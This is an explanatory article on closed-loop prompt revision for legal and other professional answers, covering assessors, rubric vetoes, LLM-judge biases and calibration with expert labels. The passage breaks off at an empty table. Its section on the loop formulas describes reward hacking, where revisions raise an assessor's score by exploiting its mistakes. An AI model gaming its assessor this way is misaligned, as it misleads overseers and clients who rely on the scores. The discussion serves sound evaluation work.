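# Revising prompts from quality feedback: closed-loop answering in law and other high-stakes professions

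## The loop and what it revises

A closed-loop answer system drafts an answer with a language model, assesses the draft, revises the model's instructions based on the assessment, and drafts again until an answer passes or the attempts run out. The term comes from control engineering, where a closed loop feeds a measurement of the output back into the input, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Ordinarily, a language model answers a prompt once, with no feedback. This single pass is the baseline for judging any loop, because a loop needs several times as many calls to the model and should produce better answers in return.

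The prompt consists of the instructions, examples, source documents and question that the model works from. The generator is the language model that writes the answer. The assessor scores the answer or finds fault with it, and can be a program, a person or another language model. A program runs deterministic checks, which are tests by fixed code, such as whether a cited case appears in the material supplied. A language model acting as assessor is called an LLM (large language model) judge, and it uses a rubric, the written criteria for scoring an answer. The threshold is the score at which the system accepts an answer without another attempt.

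### The four steps

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a mistake by a commercial legal research tool, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI. The tool treated the "undue burden" standard, which American courts used to apply to abortion restrictions, as current law. The Supreme Court had overturned that standard in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the correct answer was rational basis review, which is easier for a state to meet.

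A loop would take the same question through four steps. The generator writes a draft that contains the outdated standard. The assessor, if it has access to current case law, gives the draft a low score and adds a remark that the case behind the standard is no longer good law. The system then adjusts the prompt, perhaps by inserting the remark and a passage from *Dobbs*. The generator writes a new draft from the new prompt, and that draft goes back to the assessor. *An Integrated Framework of Prompt Engineering and Multidimensional Knowledge Graphs* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Yunnan University, lists the same four steps in its framework for legal disputes.

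Let *x* be the question, *p* the rest of the prompt, and *y* the draft. G is the generator, A the assessor, and R the procedure that rewrites the prompt.

- Generate: *y* = G(*p*, *x*)
- Assess: (*s*, *f*) = A(*x*, *y*), where *s* is a score and *f* is feedback in words
- Adjust: *p′* = R(*p*, *f*)
- Regenerate: *y′* = G(*p′*, *x*)

The system accepts *y* if *s* ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold. Otherwise *p′* replaces *p*, *y′* replaces *y*, and the cycle repeats for up to T rounds. Each round consists of assessment, prompt revision and regeneration, so the loop writes at most T + 1 drafts. Because a round ends with regeneration, the last draft needs a separate assessment before the system issues it. If that draft also scores below τ, the system should fail closed, which means marking the answer as not approved.

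The feedback *f* distinguishes this design from simple resampling, in which a system might draw ten drafts from one unchanged prompt and return the one that scored highest. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls that approach selection and treats it separately from prompt revision, since it can only return something the original prompt could already produce.

The formulas contain no term for whether *y* is correct. The loop pushes up *s*, the assessor's estimate of quality, which includes any mistakes the assessor makes. A revision can raise *s* by exploiting those mistakes without improving the answer, which researchers call reward hacking.

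### Answer text, query prompt, standing prompt

In the formulas, feedback changes the prompt, but it can also change the answer directly. The model then receives its draft and the criticism and rewrites the draft, while its instructions stay the same. In *Self-Refine* (2023), by Madaan and colleagues, a single language model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it until a stopping condition is met, with no additional training. In the abortion example, the model would replace the sentence on undue burden with one on rational basis review.

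The system builds a query prompt for one question and revises it only for that question. Here the loop would add the *Dobbs* passage to the prompt and have the generator start again, with or without access to the failed draft. *Reflexion* (2023) does something similar for software agents, turning a score or a pass/fail signal into a written summary and adding it to the context for the next attempt. The system discards the revised prompt once it has accepted an answer, so the next user who asks about abortion law may trigger the same mistake, and the system would have to correct it again.

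A standing prompt is a set of instructions that the system reuses for many questions. ProTeGi, which Reid Pryzant and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a language model describe why a prompt failed on a batch of examples, then edits the prompt to correct those faults and keeps the candidate prompts that score best. *Closed-Loop System for Automated Prompt Refinement* (Seyfi and Fang, 2025) outlines a similar design, in which one component turns low-scoring outputs into a list of action items and another uses the list to modify the system prompt. Applied to the example, such a loop might add a general rule to confirm, before citing a decision, that no later decision has overruled it.

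That rule is sensible. But a loop could as easily have produced "do not cite any decision that a later court has criticised", which also removes the undue burden error. Later courts criticise many decisions that remain binding, so the second rule would remove good authority from answers on tax, contract and employment. Wahi notes that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers, while a misleading explanation inside one refinement loop may affect one answer.

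For example, suppose a standing prompt serves 10,000 questions a month, and a revision turns 3 percent of all answers from wrong to right (repairs) and 4 percent from right to wrong (breakages). The firm now issues 100 more wrong answers a month. The case that prompted the revision looks fixed, while the new errors are spread across questions nobody was checking. The same bad change in a query prompt spoils only one answer, which still has to pass the assessor's check.

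Standing prompts, however, also have advantages. As Wahi points out, staff can keep versions of them, read what changed, compare results and roll a revision back. They can also try a revision on test questions before any client sees its effects. But staff cannot be sure of a revision's effect just from reading it, because one added line can change answers a great deal and a long addition may hardly matter.

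### Why professional answers invite loops

A loop depends on the quality of its feedback, and legal answers allow unusually specific feedback. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that audits legal answers claim by claim, describes the work that follows an AI answer as verification. The lawyer opens the source cited for each claim and checks whether it states the rule and supports the argument. An assessor can attempt the same check before the lawyer sees the answer. In one example from the paper, the audit flagged a claim that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property, because the clause cited for it concerned revenue sharing. A generator can act on that remark much more easily than on a complaint that an essay lacks elegance.

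Some of these checks are easier to automate than others. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sort citation errors from real court filings into five kinds. A citation may point to a case that does not exist, combine one case's name with another's reference, give the wrong page, misquote the opinion, or rely on a real case for a claim the case does not support. Fixed code with a good database can check whether a case exists, but checking whether it supports the claim requires reading the opinion. Unsupported claims are arguably the more dangerous error, since Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) warns that a real but irrelevant source can win a reader's trust. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support depends on jurisdiction, date, forum and procedural posture as well as on the words of the source. A loop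 that checks only whether cases exist would accept answers that cite real cases, even when those cases do not support them.

Lawyers also bear personal consequences for what they file. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 decisions worldwide since then that involve AI-fabricated material. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. If lawyers must check every proposition by hand, they lose much of the time the tool saved. A loop could leave them fewer errors to find.

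### How often AI gets the law wrong

The most frequently quoted error rates are now out of date. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four general-purpose models direct, verifiable questions about randomly chosen federal court cases, ranging from whether a case existed to what it held. The models gave false answers between 58 percent of the time (ChatGPT 4) and 88 percent of the time (Llama 2). They had no legal database, and most randomly chosen cases are obscure. Accuracy was better for newer and more prominent cases.

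Magesh and colleagues then tested products that do consult a database. These use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Between March and May 2024 they put 202 legal questions to three products and scored the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a proposition. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on a third. The usual summary is 17 to 33 percent. Qian and colleagues give 17 to 43 percent, but the upper figure does not match what Magesh and colleagues found for the commercial tools.

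The researchers deliberately chose hard questions and did not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. The products also changed during the study, so the rates do not describe the companies' current products. The causes of error may have changed less. In 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, the model reasoned badly from the documents, which often seemed relevant, while in 47 percent of those from Lexis+ AI, the search failed to find the right documents (an answer could have several causes). The two faults need different revisions, because more careful instructions will not help a generator that never received the governing case.

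In the newest direct measurement of invented citations, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models for free ChatGPT users and checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw. About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were invented or mismatched. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model and the latest they tested. At that rate, if errors were independent, about half of briefs with ten citations would contain at least one bad one. These rates are lower bounds because they exclude real cases cited for things they do not say.

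Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested that omitted problem with more recent models. Each item shows a passage from a court opinion and asks which of several holdings the cited case stands for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. The six generative models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most careful of the six, had chosen correctly 88.2 percent of the time on the standard test, where a right answer is always present. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these are probably not their best results. Still, if no authority supports the client's position, a loop that tells the model to try again may simply produce a different wrong authority.

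Other 2026 studies report much higher numbers because they count differently. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) tests AI agents on legal tasks and finds at least one hallucination in 89 percent of the best configuration's runs, but it counts a long run with one error the same as a run full of them. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) covers 510 contracts and four models, including GPT-5.2, and finds content errors in 51 to 57 percent of the clauses that the models detected. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) tests older models, including o3, on the exam's writing task and finds that 66.9 percent of their references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8 percent of their references to statutes. Prompts that added law to the worked examples lowered the rate for every model, which gives some support for revising prompts.

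More computing alone does not reliably help. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests models on cases governed by the current version of a statute and cases governed by an earlier one. All nine main model configurations scored above 70 percent on current-law cases and below 25 percent on old-law cases. Newer models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families still showed a gap between the two. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on old-law cases fell from 40.6 percent at low effort to 32.9 percent at maximum effort.

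Lawyers working alone would not necessarily do better. In a benchmark by the evaluation company Vals AI, legal and general AI products were at least as accurate as lawyers at legal research (Legal Tech Monitor, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). However, average accuracy does not measure the rate of damaging errors, and courts see the errors. One public tracker that Demir cites lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Part of the growth must reflect wider use and closer scrutiny. In 933 of the matters, the filing cited a real authority for a proposition that the authority does not support.

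## Choosing and calibrating the assessor

Before choosing an assessor, a firm has to write down what counts as a good answer. Five dimensions cover most of what makes a legal answer good: a correct conclusion, complete coverage of the issues, citations that exist, citations that support the claims they are cited for, and sound reasoning from the law and the facts. Each dimension needs its own score because an answer can do well on one and badly on another, for example by citing a real case that does not support its claim.

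A single overall score can also hide disagreement about whether an answer is correct. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar essay on partnership liability. One human examiner gave it 4 points, remarking that the candidate had not reached the correct conclusion. Claude 4.6 Opus also gave it 4, but on the ground that the conclusion came close enough to the model answer. The other two examiners gave 0 and 3, and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5.

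### Averages and vetoes

Suppose a firm weights the five dimensions as follows and sets the threshold at 80. The draft is good, except that one of the six cases it cites does not exist, so it scores zero for existence.

| Dimension | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Complete issues | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| Citations exist | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Citations support the claims | 20% | 80 | 16 |
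| Sound reasoning | 20% | 95 | 19 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **83** |

The draft passes with a fabricated citation in it, and giving citation existence more weight is a poor remedy. If the draft earns full marks on everything else, a zero for existence brings the total below 80 only if existence carries more than 20 percent of the weight. If the firm instead scores existence by the share of citations that are real, five real citations out of six earn 83 on that criterion, and no weight will make this draft fail.

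Giving some dimensions a veto works better than averaging them all. The system accepts a draft only if it passes every veto and the weighted average of the remaining dimensions reaches the threshold. A dimension should have a veto when strength elsewhere cannot make up for failing it. Invented authorities and wrong conclusions clearly meet that test, and unsupported citations meet it when the conclusion depends on them. Completeness and reasoning come in degrees, so the firm can average them, but a missing issue that would change the outcome makes the conclusion wrong and so fails the veto.

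In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an answer fails if it misses any criterion. Practising attorneys wrote 413 research questions, with an average of 9.4 yes-or-no criteria each, and judged every criterion necessary for a correct answer. The answer must also cite web addresses that lead to the authorities it claims. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4 percent of the available points but got only 42.9 percent of the questions fully right. Across all the models, 4.3 percent of runs met every criterion but failed on a citation. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, scores case analysis by adding up points for conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes. That is reasonable for ranking models, but as an acceptance rule it would let good reasoning make up for the wrong statute.

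Each veto gives the assessor another chance to reject a sound answer. If an assessor wrongly fails 5 percent of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, it will reject 37 percent of perfect answers on a rubric of nine vetoes. Real errors probably cluster, since the judge that Drozdov and colleagues used matched the attorneys' majority on 86.7 percent of whole answers. But every false rejection adds a round to the loop, which is a reason to keep the list of vetoes short.

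In *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and machines grade written legal answers, Nagl favours yes-or-no criteria, on which graders agree more than on finer scales. Code should add up the points, because language models add badly. The rubric should credit the argument and not just the expected result, since many legal questions have more than one defensible answer. Nagl also separates "not met" from "not applicable", "uncertain" and "check failed". Failed checks are common. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged one another's feedback on students' code, and 9.7 percent of the verdicts were missing or unusable. Software that silently counts these as passes or zeros distorts the score.

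A rubric doesn't help if the assessor misses a fatal error. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI judge received the examination committee's own criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, while the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody has tested whether the judge would have caught those errors if they had been listed in advance as grounds for automatic failure.

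### Four kinds of assessor

| Assessor | What it can see | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | Whether a citation or quotation exists | Whether a real source supports the claim | Almost nothing per draft, plus a good database |
| Comparison with source passages | Whether the passage supports the sentence citing it | Law that the search never found | Roughly one model call per claim |
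| LLM judge with a rubric | Coverage and reasoning across the whole answer | Often, errors on points it would get wrong itself | Cents per draft |
| Expert | All five dimensions | Less than the others, though experts disagree | Minutes to hours per draft |

A deterministic check gives the same result every time it runs on the same draft, and persuasive wording does not affect it, but it can still measure the wrong thing. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a contract-review check that passed an extract if its word overlap with the passage a human reviewer had marked reached one half. Correct extracts failed because they left out the boilerplate. Similarly, Nagl points out that code can confirm that a quoted passage exists, but not that it means in context what the assessor takes it to mean, because a writer may state a rule only to reject it.

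Comparing each claim with its source, as the GANDR audit does, comes closer to a lawyer's check, but it covers only the source passage. In the undue burden example, an older abortion decision would fully support the outdated sentence. The assessor therefore needs to check separately whether the authority is still good law.

LLM judges are cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 of them, ranging from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At those rates, having a judge read a 10,000-token draft, sources included, costs five cents or less. The harder problem is choosing what the judge compares the draft with. According to Nagl, judges without a reference answer agree with experts only on questions that the judges can answer themselves. When open models graded German criminal-law solutions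 without a sample solution or rubric, their grades had near-zero correlation with the human grades.

Most of the encouraging figures for LLM judges come from benchmarks where an expert has already written a reference or a rubric for each question. Drozdov and colleagues put about four attorney-hours into each item. A live loop gets questions that nobody has answered yet. A model can write the rubric, but Nagl reports that generated rubrics fall short of expert ones. Until that changes, a live loop should rely mainly on checks against the sources and use the judge's overall assessment as a supplement.

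Expert assessors notice the most but are also the most expensive. Jain and colleagues needed about 200 hours to label the output of five models on 366 short programs, or six to seven minutes for each program and model, and a legal memo would take longer. Experts also disagree with each other. Nagl cites a study in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German exam scripts, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

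It makes sense to run the assessor that uses the fewest resources first and send only what passes to the next one. Assessment takes more resources for a standing prompt, because each revision must be tested on many questions. In one run on 100 contract cases, Wahi used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose failures, draft a revision and review it, and about 45 million to run the test suite.

### Known biases of LLM judges

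An assessor's detection rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A lenient assessor has a low detection rate. The judges that Jain and colleagues tested accepted more than 96 percent of valid feedback, but most of them caught under 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, at 53.5 percent, but it also raised more false alarms.

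Results are quite different when judges have something to compare answers against. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, gave the judge the official answer to each question. The last two rows of the table are derived from the error counts in the papers.

| Study | What the judge had | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | The task, the student's code and its tests | Under 25% for most judges | Under 4% for most judges |
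| Drozdov and colleagues | Attorney-written criteria | 83% | 10% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | The official answer | 97% | 15% |

The studies differ in task and models, so the table cannot isolate the effect of a reference. The human raters in *Beyond Case Law* were two of its authors, who had no special legal expertise. LLM judges are not uniformly lenient. *UDHRBench* (2026) tests whether a model's responses respect human rights. In it, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the opposite.

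Judges are sometimes too lenient because they notice a defect but misjudge it. Wahi describes a judge that gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, calling the error handling defensive. In contract review, the judge was too strict, failing a system that had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal because it had not mentioned a stray semicolon.

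Answer length seems to affect judges' verdicts less than it did. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between an answer's extra length and a verdict in its favour for all 21 judges, where work from 2023 had reported large effects. But they used one set of instructions on general chat questions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on clinical answers in which long responses scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for twelve biases, including length and position, and finds that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are still susceptible to several. A firm can test its own judge by padding some of its drafts and seeing whether the scores rise.

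Position bias arises when a judge compares answers side by side. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's preference for one position departed from an even split. The departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that Qwen picked the same position about 69 percent of the time. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most repeatable judges, so getting the same verdict twice is little evidence that it is right. Scoring one draft at a time avoids position bias. If a loop compares the new draft with the old one, it should run the comparison in both orders.

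Whether judges favour their own output is more contested. Ansari and colleagues had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising physicians and rank all eight answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Each judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. A rubric did not remove the effect. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four well-known papers on self-preference and attributes, on average, 89.6 percent of the measured effect to judges being unsure which answer is better. That critique predates the medical study, which already compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, so some real preference probably remains. Using a judge from a different developer than the generator's takes little effort and is sensible whichever side is right.

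Panels of judges are a common remedy. In *GPBam* (2026), a German public-law benchmark, three judges from different developers grade each essay and the median grade counts. *GPBam* cites earlier work on German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Pooling reduces random error but keeps any error that the judges share. With 14 lenient judges, Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote detected only 19.2 percent of invalid outputs. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges objected raised detection to 30.9 percent. A median therefore suits the graded dimensions, but it can hide a fatal error that only one judge noticed.

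### How well judges agree with lawyers

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the calibration study by Drozdov and colleagues, three attorneys and three candidate judges scored 341 rubric items. The selected judge, GPT-5.4, reached a kappa of 0.715 against the attorneys' majority, while the attorneys averaged 0.644 against one another. As Nagl notes, this comparison favors the judge, because a majority score varies less than a single attorney's.

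In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) compared an automated judge with three blind human reviewers on each of 45 German case solutions. The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its pass-or-fail verdicts reached a kappa of 0.60. The reviewers' highest and lowest grades for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points on a 100-point scale. On the model-written solutions, the correlation fell to 0.64, which is the relevant figure for a loop because it assesses only model-written text.

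Lawyers also have trouble with rubrics. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys assessed answers to 30 legal tasks, written at three intended levels of quality. Their rankings from paired comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.908, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. The study used prompts to create the quality levels, which may have made the differences easy to sense but hard to itemise. For a loop, this suggests using a paired comparison to choose between two drafts, then a rubric to decide whether the better one is good enough to issue, which a comparison can't show.

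### Calibration with expert labels

None of these published rates will hold exactly for a particular firm's questions, so the firm needs to measure its own. It collects drafts its generator produced, has experts label them right or wrong without seeing the assessor's verdict, and then runs the assessor on the same drafts. Suppose the experts find 30 wrong drafts in 100.

| | Assessor rejects | Assessor accepts | Total |
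|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Right drafts | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The assessor catches 24 of the 30 flawed drafts (a detection rate of 80 percent) and wrongly flags 14 of the 70 sound ones (a false alarm rate of 20 percent). It agrees with the experts on 80 of the 100 drafts, but an assessor that accepted everything would agree on 70. Agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.62 = 0.548, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548), or 0.56. Of the 62 drafts the assessor accepts, 6 are wrong, so the error rate among issued answers falls from 30 percent to just under 10 before any revision.

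The detection figure is based on 30 wrong drafts, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from about 63 to 90 percent (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Across that range, the share of accepted drafts that are wrong falls from about 17 percent to about 5 percent as detection rises. Narrowing the interval to five points either side takes roughly 250 wrong drafts, which means labelling more than 800 drafts at this error rate. A firm can add known wrong drafts from elsewhere, since the detection rate is calculated only from wrong drafts, but the errors in them must resemble the generator's own. Errors planted deliberately may be easier to spot.

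Once a firm knows both rates, it can estimate the true share of right drafts from the share that the assessor passes. Jain and colleagues use this relation, where *P* is the pass rate, *g* the share of right drafts, *d* detection and *a* the false alarm rate:

*P* = *g*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*)

In the example, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 gives the observed 0.62. If the pass rate on first drafts later rose to 74 percent, the equation would put the share of correct drafts at 90 percent. With human labels for five models' output, a fuller version of this method predicted accuracy to within 1.2 percentage points. The method assumes that *d* and *a* stay constant across generators, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. It is even less likely to hold in a loop, which keeps redrafting until the assessor passes a draft, so the wrong drafts that survive are the kind the assessor misses.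 The revised prompt may also have come to include wording that the assessor favours.

A judge needs to be tested again whenever its underlying model is updated, because its calibration may no longer hold. Nagl cites work in which such updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Nagl also recommends simple tests with known outcomes, such as checking that the score doesn't rise when an invented authority is added and that it falls when the decisive reason is deleted.

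Experts' time is scarce, and some drafts are more useful to label than others. Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, start with no labels. They pick a varied set of cases on which the judge's score changes most when they reword the input or increase the model's randomness, and ask people to label those. A model then compares the judge's scores with the labels and rewrites the judge's prompt. These cases are good for tuning, but the firm needs a separate random sample to estimate the judge's detection rate, because the selection deliberately favours uncertain cases.

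### Six rounds on one judge

A firm that finds its judge too lenient will usually rewrite the rubric first. Wahi tried this on a judge that rated 54 code repositories from 1 to 5, and measured how often its scores exactly matched the reference scores and how far off they were on average.

| Round | Change | Exact match | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions against leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
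| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar fault in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting brought no improvement. The sixth round kept the rubric unchanged but made the judge write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. Wahi's explanation is that a model that gives its score first then produces reasons to defend it. This is plausible, and reversing the order takes no extra effort.

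The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The jump is from 23 repositories to 28, and the gain over the original rubric is only three. Wahi ran each round once, with models from a single family. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories. A model that Wahi had tuned to come within 0.3 points of them on average scored the other 39, so for most of the set the table measures agreement between models. The final prompt matched 80 percent of the labels on the 15-repository subset used for tuning, but only 51.9 percent on the full set. Overfitting probably explains much of that gap, though the change from human to model-made labels may have contributed.

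A larger experiment supports the finding about rewording. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an editor model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most, without using any human labels. Across almost 130,000 judge requests, the clearer wording increased agreement among the judges in some cases but had no detectable effect on their agreement with human raters.

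Adding legal content can improve an assessor's agreement with human graders, but the effect depends on the model. Nagl reviews a study of German exam scripts in which giving GPT-5 both the sample solution and the grading scheme raised its agreement from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law and from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, a later model, so even a change that should help has to be tested again on the labelled drafts.

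## Turning feedback into a better prompt

When an assessor rejects a draft, the system has to change something before the generator tries again. It has four main options, and the best one depends on why the draft failed.

| Why the draft failed | What to change | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| A claim goes further than the source cited for it | Append a correction to the query prompt | This one |
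| The prompt lacked the governing authority | Add the missing source material | This one |
| The draft skipped an issue or ran two together | Restructure the task into smaller steps | This one, or all questions of its type |
| The same fault keeps appearing in different answers | Rewrite the standing prompt | All later ones |

### A worked example

This illustration uses an invented software agreement with three clauses:

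1. The Client shall pay a charge of $5,000 on the first day of each month.
2. Either party may end this agreement by giving 60 days' written notice.
3. If the Client ends this agreement within 12 months of its start date, the Client shall pay an exit fee equal to two monthly charges.

The agreement began on 1 January. The client asks when it would end if they gave notice on 10 September, and what leaving would cost. The first prompt contains the contract, the question and one instruction: "Answer from the contract and cite a clause for every statement."

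The generator outputs: "The agreement will end on 9 November, 60 days after notice (clause 2). You will owe an exit fee of $10,000 because you are leaving within 12 months (clause 3). The supplier must refund the part of November's charge that covers the days after 9 November (clause 1)."

The end date and the exit fee are right. The contract doesn't provide for a refund, though one sounds fair. A deterministic check that each cited clause exists would pass this draft, because the contract has a clause 1. An assessor that compares claims with their sources should reject the draft.

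Suppose the assessor's only remark is "improve accuracy". This doesn't identify which of the three statements is wrong. The generator might keep the refund and cut the exit fee to $5,000, or add warnings to all three statements. A more useful finding would be: "The refund sentence cites clause 1, which sets the amount and due date of the monthly charge. No clause mentions refunds. The end date and the exit fee are supported."

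The system appends a correction to the query prompt: "An earlier draft said the supplier must refund part of November's charge. No clause provides for this, so do not say a refund is due. If the contract does not settle a point, say so. Keep the end date and the exit fee."

The second draft reads: "The agreement will end on 9 November, 60 days after notice (clause 2). You will owe an exit fee of $10,000 because you are leaving within 12 months (clause 3). You will also owe November's full charge of $5,000 on 1 November (clause 1). The contract does not provide for a refund of any part of it." The whole draft goes back to the assessor because the sentence about November's charge is new.

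The finding covers all three clauses. If the assessor had checked the claim only against clause 1, it could have reported only that clause 1 does not support a refund, and the generator might have kept the claim and cited clause 2 instead. The permission to say that the contract is silent matters for the same reason, because the models Demir tested often picked a wrong authority.

### What feedback has to contain

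The finding in the example names the faulty claim, explains why it fails, quotes or describes the source, and lists what the generator should keep. Experiments on translation give some support for this level of detail. In *LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023), Google's PaLM 2 translated text and then revised each translation once, with different kinds of feedback. The most detailed feedback listed the location, type and severity of each error, and came from a model trained on errors that human annotators had marked. The table gives English-to-German results on an automatic quality score, where higher is better.

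| Feedback given | All 2,037 translations | The 465 with a detected error |
|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 83.1 | 77.0 |
| A request to improve | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| A score | 83.2 | 77.2 |
| Whether there is an error | 83.3 | 77.9 |
| Location, type and severity | 83.5 | 78.6 |

Asking the model only to improve the translations left the faulty ones about as good as before but lowered the overall average by more than four points. The drop must therefore have come from the other translations, which the model rewrote because it was asked to, even though the feedback model had found nothing wrong with them. In the other direction tested, Chinese to English, the same request helped slightly.

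Human raters agreed with the ranking. For German translations with detected errors, they preferred the revision made with detailed feedback to the one made after a bare request in 39 percent of cases, and the reverse in 16 percent. The margin over score-only feedback was much narrower, at 33 to 27 percent. PaLM 2 is several generations old, and newer models probably handle vague requests better, but the generator still needs feedback that identifies which parts to leave alone.

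A system also has to decide which answers to revise. *ProRefine* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2025) revises the query prompt while the generator is still writing. After every ten tokens, a larger model comments on the partial answer and rewrites the prompt, up to 25 times. With Llama 3.1 8B on 254 algebra problems, a single pass without revision got 58.6 percent right. Running the loop on every question lowered that to 39.8 percent. Running it only on questions where an LLM judge had rejected the first answer gave 60.6 percent, and running it only where the first answer was actually wrong gave 65.7 percent.

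Revising only wrong answers cannot break a right one, so the gain of about 7 points came entirely from repairs. If the loop made the same repairs when it revised everything, its net loss of about 19 points means it broke roughly 26 points' worth of right answers. On easier school maths problems, revising everything raised accuracy slightly, from 81.9 to 84.3 percent. The test used small models, but a loop that reopens accepted answers risks breaking right ones with any model.

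### Adding sources and restructuring the task

The second draft in the example tells the client that the contract does not provide for a refund. The client may still want to know whether general contract law gives them one. The prompt does not contain the answer, so the finding should go to the search system with the jurisdiction and date. The passage the system retrieves should then go into the query prompt.

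Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with code in *GEPA*. GEPA is mainly a method for rewriting standing prompts, but one experiment used it to help GPT-4o write programs for a specialised AMD chip. When a program failed, the error message became a search query, and GEPA used the matching sections of the technical manual to rewrite the prompt. Programs written with up to ten rounds of ordinary error feedback used 4.25 percent of the chip's parallel processing capacity on average. Adding manual sections by ordinary retrieval raised this to 16.33 percent, and GEPA reached 30.52 percent. The paper presents these as early results, and GEPA also searched over many prompts, so the manual sections account for only part of its gain. The retrieval result alone suggests that, for an unfamiliar chip, missing knowledge limited the programs more than too few attempts did.

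Restructuring helps when the generator has the material but uses it badly. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called *Self-Thought*. After its first answer, the model describes the task instead of criticising the answer. It lists the known quantities, the constraints and the kind of problem, then answers again using that description. The paper compares one round of this with one round of Self-Refine's self-criticism. The table shows mean accuracy in percent over five sets of puzzles and competition maths problems.

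| Model | First answer | After Self-Refine | After restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
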